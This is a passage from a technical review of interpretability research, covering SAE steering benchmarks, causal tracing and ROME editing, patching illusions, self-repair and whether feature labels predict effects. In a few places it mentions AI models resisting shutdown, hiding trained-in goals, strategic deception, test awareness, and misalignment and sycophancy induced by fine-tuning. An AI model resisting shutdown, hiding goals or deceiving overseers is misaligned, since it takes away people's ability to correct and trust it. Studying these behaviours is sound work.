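The result is less of a reversal than it sounds, because the reply compares selected features and simple tags with a LoRA score that Wu and colleagues obtained on their own, often more awkward, concepts. Prompting also improved with the simpler tags, and LoRA might have too. The selected features steered better than random ones even under their original labels, so part of the gain came from choosing better features rather than from relabelling them. Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it separately for each concept. The method also did not steer Llama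 3.1 8B well.

They also found errors in the scoring. When they amplified an ornithology feature and asked for the history of Walt Disney, the model described him as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches and sparrows. The judge scored this answer 0 for the concept. A benchmark score can therefore be too low even when the label is right.

### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

If interpretable features are more useful, SAEs with more interpretable features should be better for steering models. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this on 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six sparsity levels for each of three language models. They measured interpretability with the SAEBench score for labels, described earlier, and steering with the AxBench score.

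To compare the two rankings, they took every pair of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Leaving ties aside, the measure, Kendall's τ, is

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / (all pairs)

Across the 4,005 possible pairs of the 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where τ was 0.54, and disappeared among those with several hundred active features per token.

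They then kept only the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. The average steering score more than doubled in all three models, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma 2 2B. They report a 52.52 per cent improvement over an earlier way of selecting features, but this figure comes from subtracting one method's percentage gain over unselected features from the other's. Comparing the two methods' scores directly gives an improvement of about 30 per cent.

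After selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang, Hu and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that an SAE's average label score is a poor basis for choosing an SAE for steering. The interpretability score still described each SAE as a whole, while the steering score covered only the selected features, so whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same SAE remains open.

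### Success with the wrong label

These results favour testing a method on the task itself, but a method can succeed at a task even when it labels a feature wrongly. In the toy network described earlier, deleting the mislabelled "medicine" feature removes every warning from medical answers, so no baseline could do better on that task. The deletion also removes the chemical warnings, but the task score would not show this.

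Nanda and colleagues recognise this risk in their own main example. Anthropic used a steering vector to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, but the vector might track fictional scenarios instead. Similarly, the success of the clearer prompt in the shutdown study doesn't rule out self-preservation, because a model with a mild preference for staying on might also obey a sufficiently clear order. Nanda and colleagues mention that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown with that prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.

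### When a proxy task stops tracking the goal

A proxy task can also lose its connection to the goal as researchers get better at it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions and still miss strategic deception altogether.

In a well-known auditing exercise, researchers had to discover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. They had access to the training data, which included some obviously suspicious documents. Nanda and colleagues note that some successful solutions amounted to an elaborate search of that data, and doubt that this would work on a real hidden goal. Marks, who worked on the exercise, agrees that plain semantic search was a good baseline.

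Proponents reply that tasks and baselines can change. They advise researchers to keep looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, to test on different kinds of data, and to replace a task when it no longer serves that goal. This has worked to some extent. Better baselines exposed weak results for SAEs, and the response to AxBench showed the effect of poor labels.

But researchers have to notice the problem first, and they can't see it in the proxy score. To find out whether the lie detector responds to lies or to admissions, they have to ask what it represents and test it on cases where the two differ. Checking the proxy therefore means asking whether the label is true, which the pragmatic approach was meant to avoid.

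Other critics worry about the programme's effect on research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods need extra resources but have to compete with methods that never look inside the model. Work then survives if it wins that comparison, whether or not it produced any understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but expect that too many already do.

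### When a useful result supports a label

Success is evidence for a label only when the label helped produce it. A difference-in-means vector can steer well whatever anyone calls it, because the examples determine its direction. In the professor and nurse case, a person chose which features to delete by reading their labels, so the improvement is evidence that those labels were roughly right. This is still true even though the word-deletion baseline shows that the task was easier than it had seemed.

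Success is also more informative when nobody selected the feature for the task. Nanda and colleagues point to SAE features that seemed to track whether a model had learned facts about a person or thing. Steering with them affected whether the model responded "I don't know". They remark that there are many ways to find a vector with this effect by searching for one. These features were found without reference to refusing to answer, so the effect was a real test of their label. But it tested only one behaviour, and a label such as "unknown entity" implies a good deal about others.

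## Does knowing where a behaviour is computed tell us what is computed there?

An intervention can produce the expected change for reasons largely unrelated to what that part of the network normally does. In the best-studied example, factual recall, researchers located facts inside a language model, edited them there, and took the successful edits as evidence that the model had stored them in that place.

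### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where GPT-2 XL stores facts such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. The clean run used the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the corrupted run used the same prompt with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle". The researchers then restored clean activations in the corrupted run and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

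Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

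To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by altering one weight matrix in one MLP block. ROME treats this matrix, W, as a lookup table. A vector k, the key, identifies the subject, and Wk is what the block returns for it. The edit has to make the block return a new vector v for the same key. Without a correction that protects other stored keys, it is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

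Multiplying W′ by k gives v. For a key perpendicular to k the added term is zero, so the edit leaves that subject alone.

In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new answer more likely than the old one in 100 per cent of cases (rounded), and in 96.4 per cent when the researchers rephrased the prompt. Edits generalised best around layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had picked out. Meng and colleagues took these results as confirmation that the middle MLP blocks store the facts.

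This evidence is weaker than it looks. ROME finds v by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can determine the answer, but this may also be true of layers that normally play no part in recalling it. The comparison between layers also relied on averages over many facts. These averages can match even if the tracing result for a given fact doesn't help predict where to edit that fact.

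### Testing the link fact by fact

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked 652 individual facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. They repeated the main test on GPT-2 XL. Existing methods edit layers 4 to 9 of GPT-J, but tracing located many of the facts in other layers.

For each fact, they measured two things at a range of layers. The first was the tracing effect, which is the recovery score from activation patching, calculated with probabilities instead of logit differences. In one of their examples, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. A restoration that brought it back to 0.462 would have a tracing effect of 0.5. The second was the rewrite score, which measures how far an edit raises the probability of the new answer:

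rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If the model stores a fact where the tracing effect is large, editing there should work better. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most layers.

Hase and colleagues then used regression to predict the rewrite score from the choice of layer, from the tracing effect, or from both. They tried four editing methods: ROME, a successor called MEMIT that spreads the edit over several layers, and fine-tuning of one layer or of five. They also tried five editing goals, because tracing might be a better guide to some changes than to others. The goals were inserting a false fact, erasing a fact, strengthening a fact, making the model give the answer it gave under noise, and making it give the right answer to a noised prompt. The table shows the percentage of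 variance in the rewrite score that each regression explains, for four of the twenty combinations of method and goal.

| Goal and method | Layer alone | Tracing effect alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false fact, ROME | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Erase a fact, ROME | 85.7 | 1.9 | 85.8 |
| Reproduce the answer given under noise, ROME | 29.4 | 1.7 | 31.0 |
| Force the right answer from a noised prompt, fine-tuning of five layers | 63.4 | 10.0 | 66.6 |

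The last row is the best case for tracing. Across all twenty combinations, the tracing effect explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variance than the layer alone. Forcing the right answer from a noised prompt is also the goal most similar to tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

A ceiling effect does not seem to fully explain this result. ROME inserts false facts almost perfectly at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing added hardly anything even when the choice of layer left most of the variation unexplained, as when ROME had to reproduce the answer the model gave under noise. The result also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, and when the researchers located facts by setting activations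 to zero.

### Two replies

Hase and colleagues think tracing still shows where the model carries information about a fact as it processes a prompt, while editing experiments show where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer may be able to override what several others contribute. Tracing also drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works best on average.

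If this reply is right, tracing can still be a sound method, but the inference that Meng and colleagues drew from editing fails. If an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't hold the fact, a successful edit can't confirm that the fact is held there.

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that location does help researchers edit a fact if they find the layers that look it up, rather than the later components that turn it into an answer. Methods that measure only the effect on the output tend to find the later components, and an edit there may block one way of expressing the fact while leaving the fact in the model.

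In their main test, they edited the sports that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B associate with 16 or 64 athletes. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes to predict an athlete's sport from the activations and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned only those layers and compared the result with fine-tuning the same number of weights in places chosen by causal tracing.

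The two edits differed most on tests that didn't resemble the training prompt. On multiple-choice questions, models with edited lookup layers gave the new sport over 40 per cent more often than any of the others. The researchers also retrained each edited model on the original sports of half the athletes and tested it on the other half. About 20 per cent of the old answers came back after lookup edits, compared with up to 63 per cent after edits guided by tracing. In models edited at the traced locations, probes could still identify the original sport from the early layers almost perfectly.

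Guo and colleagues therefore agree with Hase and colleagues about output-based tracing, which often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model. Their better locations came with an account of what each stage does, which for the sports facts rested on probes and earlier research as well as interventions. But most ways of choosing the weights did about equally well when the task was to change every athlete in a sport to golf. On a more varied set of facts, the lookup edits again held up best under multiple-choice questions, but retraining brought back almost nothing regardless of where the edit had been made.

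Researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the original traces on Gemma-2-2B and edits layers 3 to 10 on that basis. It also compares the results of editing eight different bands of layers, which is more direct evidence for the choice.

### How a patch can open an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, helps to explain why an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Its toy network, mentioned earlier, turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes

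output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The output always equals x. Here h₃ drives it, h₁ is the disconnected unit and h₂ the dormant one.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher patches from a run in which the input is 5 and the values are (5, 0, 5). Patching h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Patching h₂ alone changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. Now the researcher patches along the diagonal between them, v = (0.71, 0.71, 0). The two runs differ by 4/√2 along v, so the patch adds

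(4/√2) · v = (2, 2, 0)

The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1, or 5. By this test the diagonal seems to carry the input, although h₃ never changed. The variation in h₁ made the patch large, and the patch also changed h₂. Patching h₁ and h₂ in full gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1, so patching a whole subspace can have less effect than patching one direction within it.

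In GPT-2 small, each MLP block has 3,072 neurons but returns only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity cannot affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the signal GPT-2 small uses to identify which name comes first in the indirect object task. They searched in the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and in the residual stream after that layer.

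The table shows the percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that each patch removed. A value above 100 means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average. The last row gives the share of cases in which patching the direction changed the model's prediction.

| What the researchers patched | MLP block, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8 | 123.6 |
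| The direction found by DAS | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Predictions changed by patching the direction | 4.2 | 74.8 |

In the MLP block, most of the direction's effect depended on activity that cannot reach the output by itself, and patching the whole block slightly helped the model. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. (No part of the stream is disconnected from everything later, so there the researchers removed the part that the name mover heads ignore when choosing where to attend.)

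They found that they could approximate ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL with an intervention on a single direction. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, almost none of the effect remained. An edit can therefore work by creating a new route to the answer, whether or not the layer was storing the fact. This isn't a flaw in the edit, since its purpose is to change the model, but it makes the edit poor evidence about what the layer did before.

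### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, reject that description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They think these directions reflect how networks really represent information across many neurons. They also argue that removing the disconnected part is a bad test, because even h₃ in the toy network fails it. Changes along (0, −1, 2) don't affect the output, and h₃ has a component in that direction. Removing that component leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

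That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. A patch normally uses a vector of length 1, which makes the hidden values (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5, so h₃ passes. The misleading diagonal then also passes, because the network has only one output and every direction has the same connected part. The toy network illustrates how the problem arises but is too small to show whether the test can detect it.

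The objections to the experiments on real models are stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that patching the MLP direction changed GPT-2's prediction in only 4.2 per cent of cases, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. Percentages of a logit difference can also be misleading. If the right name has a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component matters if patching it removes half the difference, even if that patch alone can't change the answer.

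In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just return the second fact's answer, without doing anything more general. They would train the direction on many examples and test it on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did in the indirect object task.

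Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a unit. Rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the diagonal look like the natural variable and h₃ like a mixture, and Makelov and colleagues concede that nothing in the network favours either view. In a real transformer, a similar rotation would have to mix MLP blocks with the residual stream, which they think would give a worse explanation. Their case against the MLP direction rests mainly on the results from the whole-block patch and the random weights, and the reply does not offer another explanation for either result.

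### When the network compensates for damage

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a component because removing it has little effect. Other components may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. In GPT-2, for example, backup name movers take over when researchers ablate the main ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall and found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have encouraged backups.

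Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of the right answer. When a researcher ablates it, a later head that normally adds nothing adds 3. The logit falls by only 1, so the ablation understates the first head's usual contribution by three quarters. Measuring what each component adds to the logit before and after the ablation would reveal both the loss of 4 and the gain of 3.

Some of this compensation requires no backup component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) attributes part of it to the normalisation step that rescales the residual stream. In a simplified version that divides the stream by its length, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). If ablating a component removes the 3, the stream is (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1). The second value after normalisation rises from 0.8 to 1 even though no other component changed its output.

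Layers can also counteract each other without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven families of open models, the similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, so each layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. For unrelated vectors with that many dimensions, the similarity would almost always be within 0.05 of zero. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

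Ablating such a layer therefore removes both its contribution and much of the correction that would have followed, so the measured effect is only the difference between the two. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and later layers remove the unsuitable ones. The measurements fit that account but don't establish it. The pattern is absent from GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup name movers.

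### The corrupted input changes the answer

Meng and colleagues used noise, which Zhang and Nanda compared with word swaps, as described earlier. In GPT-2 XL, the layer-16 peak that seemed to locate the facts was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped subjects. This doesn't make noise wrong in every case, since Zhang and Nanda found sharper peaks with swaps on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J.

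They know more about what noise does in the indirect object task. One early head normally helps by detecting the repeated name. When they used noise as the corruption, two of their three measures made this head look harmful. Its usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, which suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism they were trying to measure.

Swaps reveal only what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, replacing Angela Merkel with Joe Biden cannot reveal components that represent "political leader", because both are political leaders.

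The layer where tracing finds the strongest effect can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports traces of the Eiffel Tower's location with three different phrasings. The effect was strongest at layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a sentence about the most iconic structure in the city. Results tended to fall in a similar region of the model, so tracing may identify a range of layers, but it isn't precise enough to support a claim like "layer 16 stores this fact".

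### From a location to a function

The residual-stream direction for name position shows how to go further. Makelov and colleagues tested it on sentences with new names, objects and templates. They found that the S-inhibition heads, which earlier work had identified as the source of the position signal, write to it. To see how it is used, they compared it with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. The cosine similarity was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Wu and colleagues independently found the signal in the same place, where their swaps produced the predicted answer about 70 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent in the MLP block. Both sides therefore agree about this direction.

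Controls can rule out simpler explanations. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two when patching attention heads involved in following a rule. One takes activations from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, so any remaining effect must come from something other than the particular tokens. The other patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads outside the proposed circuit. The main patch must have a larger effect than both controls to count as evidence for the circuit.

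If an ablation has little effect, researchers can check whether later components have changed their contributions, and ablate any apparent backups at the same time. If patching one direction has a large effect, they can compare that effect with the effect of patching the whole component, and with the effect of a direction found by the same search method in a network with random weights. Repeating the experiment with different corruptions and phrasings shows whether the location depends on the prompts.

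None of these checks determines what the location represents. To find out, the researcher needs to test a prediction that competing descriptions don't share. Suppose a layer seems to hold the city of the Space Needle. If it does, replacing its activation with the one for the Eiffel Tower should change the model's answers about the city, the country and the local language, but not about the tower's height or the year it opened. If those change too, the layer probably represents which landmark it is. If only the answer to the original prompt changes, the patch controls that answer, but it would be a mistake to describe what was patched as the model's knowledge of the city.

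## Does a label taken from what activates a feature predict the feature's effect?

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (December 2025), Dupre la Tour and Mossing of OpenAI looked for the SAE features behind two faults in language models. One was broad misalignment, which had appeared in a model after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. The other was a tendency to endorse users' beliefs inappropriately. The researchers then amplified these features in models that behaved well, and the same feature had the strongest effect for both faults. They report that misalignment rose by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent. These are presumably percentage points, since the first steered model had shown no misalignment before.

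The feature's description depends on whether it is based on the texts that activate the feature, the tokens it promotes or its effect on the model's output. GPT-5 summarised the texts that activate it most as long-form political argument, including "emotionally charged public commentary". The tokens that the feature's direction promotes include "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable" and "evil". When the researchers amplified the feature, the model wrote text that GPT-5 called provocative, aggressive and incendiary. The researchers named it the "provocative" feature, after this effect.

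Someone with only the first description would have had little reason to suspect this feature when a model gave dangerous health advice. The description was partly right, since angry rhetoric is common in political writing, but it emphasised the subject matter, while the effect seems to depend on the tone.

### Choosing features by attribution

The researchers found the feature because they didn't start from labels or from activity alone. An earlier OpenAI study, which linked this kind of misalignment to a "toxic persona" feature in 2025, first picked the features whose activity changed most after fine-tuning, then steered with each of them. Steering with every feature would have taken too much compute, so the study couldn't find any cause that the first step missed. A feature can also easily change a lot without causing the fault. For example, fine-tuning on bad health advice might make a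 feature for medical vocabulary more active, although the vocabulary isn't what makes the advice bad.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing replaced the first step with attribution. They estimate how much harder it would be for the model to produce a given answer if the feature were at its average level:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the feature's direction. The vector g is the gradient of the loss, which is low when the model assigns the answer a high probability. The first bracket, with its minus sign, is how much each extra unit of the direction lowers the loss. The second is how much more of the direction is present at this token than on average.

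Suppose the activation contains 3 units of the feature's direction, 2 more than usual, and each extra unit lowers the loss on a harmful answer by 0.2. Then δ = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If each extra unit raises the loss on a harmless answer to the same prompt by 0.1, δ for that answer is −0.2. The difference, 0.6, measures how much more the feature raises the likelihood of the harmful answer than of the harmless one. The researchers averaged these differences over 35 pairs of answers for misalignment and 148 for undesirable validation, and kept the top 100 features.

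A feature needs both a strong gradient and unusual activity to score well. Scoring by gradient alone would pick out features that could produce the answer if active, including many that were inactive. Scoring by activity alone would have the same weakness as the earlier method.

For both faults, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from the fault than the other selection did, and their average effect was larger. This fits Guo, Li and Chen's finding that gradients predicted the direction of an ablation's effect far better than correlations did, but it comes from only two case studies. The formula also relies on a single gradient, which can mislead, as described earlier. Because it leaves out the SAE's encoder, it measures how much of a direction is present even at tokens where the SAE would count the feature as inactive.

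### Input scores and output scores

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad and colleagues measured the gap between activity and effect for thousands of features. They first used the logit lens, which passes a feature's direction straight to the model's final step and lists the tokens that direction would promote. They kept the top 20 tokens, here called T, and computed two scores.

For the input score, they take up to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and note the most active token in each:

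input score = (most active tokens that are in T) / (all most active tokens)

For the output score, they give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature:

output score = P_after − P_before, where P = (1 − r/V) × p

V is the size of the vocabulary, and r and p are the rank and probability of the highest-ranked token in T. If amplification moves "hair" to the top of the ranking and raises its probability from almost zero to 0.8, the output score is about 0.8.

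Two features from Gemma 2 show the difference between input and output scores. One, in layer 8, is active on "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Amplifying it strongly makes the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The other, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it moderately makes the model produce a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

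The first feature is more troubling because its activating tokens and the logit lens both point to "primary", but neither predicted the feature's effect. Checking one against the other would not have revealed the problem, because two descriptions can agree when both are about the input.

Across 2,600 features in Gemma 2 2B and 4,200 in Gemma 2 9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network, and high output scores were typical of the last third. Features that scored high on both often promoted a word that commonly appears with the labelled word. For example, a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses". In the middle layers both scores tended to be low, perhaps because features there take part in intermediate steps and don't promote particular tokens directly. OpenAI's provocative feature comes from a middle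 layer, so a low output score doesn't mean a feature is useless for steering.

Filtering out features with low output scores improved steering. On AxBench, it raised the average score in Gemma 2 9B from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, but they compare their filtered features with AxBench's published SAE scores, 0.19 and 0.14, which their own unfiltered run had already beaten. Prompting scored about 1.07 in both layers. Each feature was also paired with its own concept, so the filter removed concepts from the test, whereas the other methods had been scored on all of them.

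The experiments covered single features from one family of models. The output score only tests whether a feature promotes the tokens that the logit lens lists, so a feature that changes tone or the steps of an argument could affect the model a good deal and still score poorly.

### Labels taken from the output

If activating texts are a poor guide to effects, researchers can write labels from the output instead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who described the business-competition feature that promotes talk of war, recommend using both the texts that activate a feature and the tokens that its direction promotes.

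Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use no texts to label features. They use the model's weights to compute which tokens a feature's direction promotes, and flag the feature if the top ten tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and a few tokens dominate. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models met these criteria, though that share depends on thresholds they set by inspection.

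They then removed 100 flagged features in each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, testing each feature on the passage that activated it most. As a control, they removed an unflagged feature of similar size that was active at the same position. Removing the flagged feature changed the logit more in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for flagged features, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

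That is a large effect, and it shows that a label based on weights can predict which token a feature will affect. But the test was favourable, because each feature was tested on the passage that suited it best, the comparison measured the size of the change and not its sign, and most features were not flagged and have no label of this kind.

Labels taken from activating text predict a feature's effect better when they are very simple. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that are active on one word and its close variants. For 89 per cent of them, the token that the feature's direction promotes most is that same word, compared with 12 per cent of other features. The researchers also removed single-token features in five models and, for comparison, random features of similar activity. In 178 of 208 layer tests,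 removing the single-token features lowered the word's logit significantly more.

A label like "the word *seven*" usually predicts the direction of a feature's effect, but it is less reliable for the size. Removing a feature lowered the logit by an average of 0.52 for numbers but 0.07 for proper nouns, and 13 per cent of the proper-noun features changed it by more than 0.1. The effect also depended on who had trained the SAE. When the researchers read the same layer with the logit lens, the word stayed within twice its original rank after 96 to 98 per cent of removals with the Llama Scope SAEs, compared with 62 to 71 per cent with Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models.

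Such features make up only 1.48 per cent of a layer's dictionary in GPT-2 small and 0.14 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. For the removal tests, the researchers chose features whose directions resembled a word's own vector, because selecting by activating text yielded almost none in the Llama Scope SAEs. The 178 successes are therefore weaker evidence about labels taken from activating text than the 89 per cent figure is.

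### A direction that works and a feature that stays silent

Labels based on the output can fail in the opposite way, by naming something that never activates the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, demonstrated this in a toy network that compresses 32 known properties into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Some pairs of properties point in opposite directions along one axis. An SAE trained on this network may learn a single feature for the whole axis. Its encoder only passes positive values, so the feature activates for one property in the pair and never for the other.

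The feature's direction is almost exactly opposite to the second property's direction. Removing the feature when that property is present does nothing, because the feature is already at zero. But pushing it in the negative direction raised the property's output by about 310 times the average change in the other outputs. A monitor that relied on this feature would therefore miss the property, even though a person could use the feature to steer it.

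Bal states in the abstract that up to 77 per cent of features that pass a standard test of recovery are inert (never active when their property is present). His experiment supports a much smaller figure. The 77 per cent is 17 of 22 best matches in an SAE that he had deliberately degraded, and few of those matches reached the similarity of 0.90 needed to pass the test. When he repeated the experiment under stricter control, 3 of 18 recovered features were inert in the degraded SAE and 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. He also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Seven had a match at a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of the seven matching features was inert. These samples are too small to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

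### Anthropic's test on social bias

People who steer models usually want to change behaviour, which is a larger effect than promoting a token. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether feature labels predict such changes. The researchers took 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed related to social bias or political views, and measured how steering with each one changed the model's answers to multiple-choice questions. Steering between −5 and 5 on their scale did little harm to the model's general knowledge, but stronger steering quickly damaged it.

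Some labels predicted their features' effects well. Over that range, a feature labelled as an anti-abortion stance increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and one labelled as left-wing ideologies lowered it by 47. Two other features, labelled as neutrality and as balancing several perspectives, reduced bias scores in all nine categories of a standard benchmark, and the second did so without lowering accuracy.

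Other labels were misleading:

- "Gender bias awareness" increased the gender bias score by 10 per cent. It also increased the age bias score by 13 per cent, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age.
- The anti-abortion feature shifted answers about immigration by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature that was specifically about immigration shifted them by 3.9.

The first of these is partly due to the label's form. "Gender bias awareness" names a topic without indicating whether strengthening the feature will make a model more or less biased. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have put too much emphasis on gender.

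Broad side effects may not mean that a feature's label is wrong. In preliminary tests, written instructions had side effects about as broad as those of the features. If asking a model in plain words to oppose abortion also changes its answers on immigration, the link between the two topics is in the model. The label "anti-abortion stance" could then be accurate, and the mistake would be to assume that an accurate label implies a narrow effect.

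The study covered 29 features out of millions. It estimated each answer's probability from ten samples, which is noisy, and it steered the model during both the question and the answer. But its main finding doesn't depend on precise numbers. Even among features the researchers had picked for their relevance, some labels predicted the feature's effect and others did not, and the labels gave no indication of which ones would.

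### The coffee feature that responds to coffins

Sometimes a label fails to predict a feature's effect because it misdescribes what activates the feature. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined a feature in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B whose automatic label is "references to coffee". The feature activates on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". They gave the model the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when they suppressed the feature.

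Here the feature's activity and effect matched, and a label such as "the letters *coff*" would have predicted both. The same was true of a "Morocco" feature that also responded to "morsel" and "morals", and of a feature for "exposure to hazards" that was equally active on a photographer's exposure settings. Suppressing the "exposure" feature removed the word "exposure" from an answer about cameras.

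Ronge and colleagues also found labels that did predict a feature's effect. A feature labelled as regret, mourning and sadness made the model give a sorrowful answer to a cheerful prompt about summer. One labelled as "would have" and similar phrases filled an explanation of photosynthesis with hypothetical statements. A different coffee feature, in layer 18, responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink, and suppressing it kept coffee out of an answer.

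But the wording of a label didn't distinguish good labels from bad ones. Three features, in layers 6, 19 and 29, were all labelled "references to coffee" but steered the model differently. Five coffee features in layer 18 had distinct labels, such as "coffee culture" and "drinks, particularly wine and coffee". When the researchers chose ten terms to suit each label, the features did not respond most strongly to their own terms. The wine-and-coffee feature depended on phrases like "cup of" and "drank", and it was active on "cup of poison".

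The effect also depended on steering strength. At low strength, a tennis feature changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer. The answer became tennis only when the researchers doubled the strength. These are selected examples from one model, so they can show that such failures happen but not how often.

### When the effect changes with the context

The "coff" feature needs a better label. For other features the effect itself may vary from one text to the next, which would be a problem for any short label. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this by removing the same feature in many different contexts and comparing the results. For each context they compute

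Δ = φ(ĥ) − φ(h̄)

where h̄ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, ĥ is the same reconstruction without the feature, and φ is the rest of the model, up to the logits. Δ is then a list of changes, one for each token in the vocabulary. Starting from the reconstruction, and not from the original activation, keeps the SAE's own errors out of the comparison.

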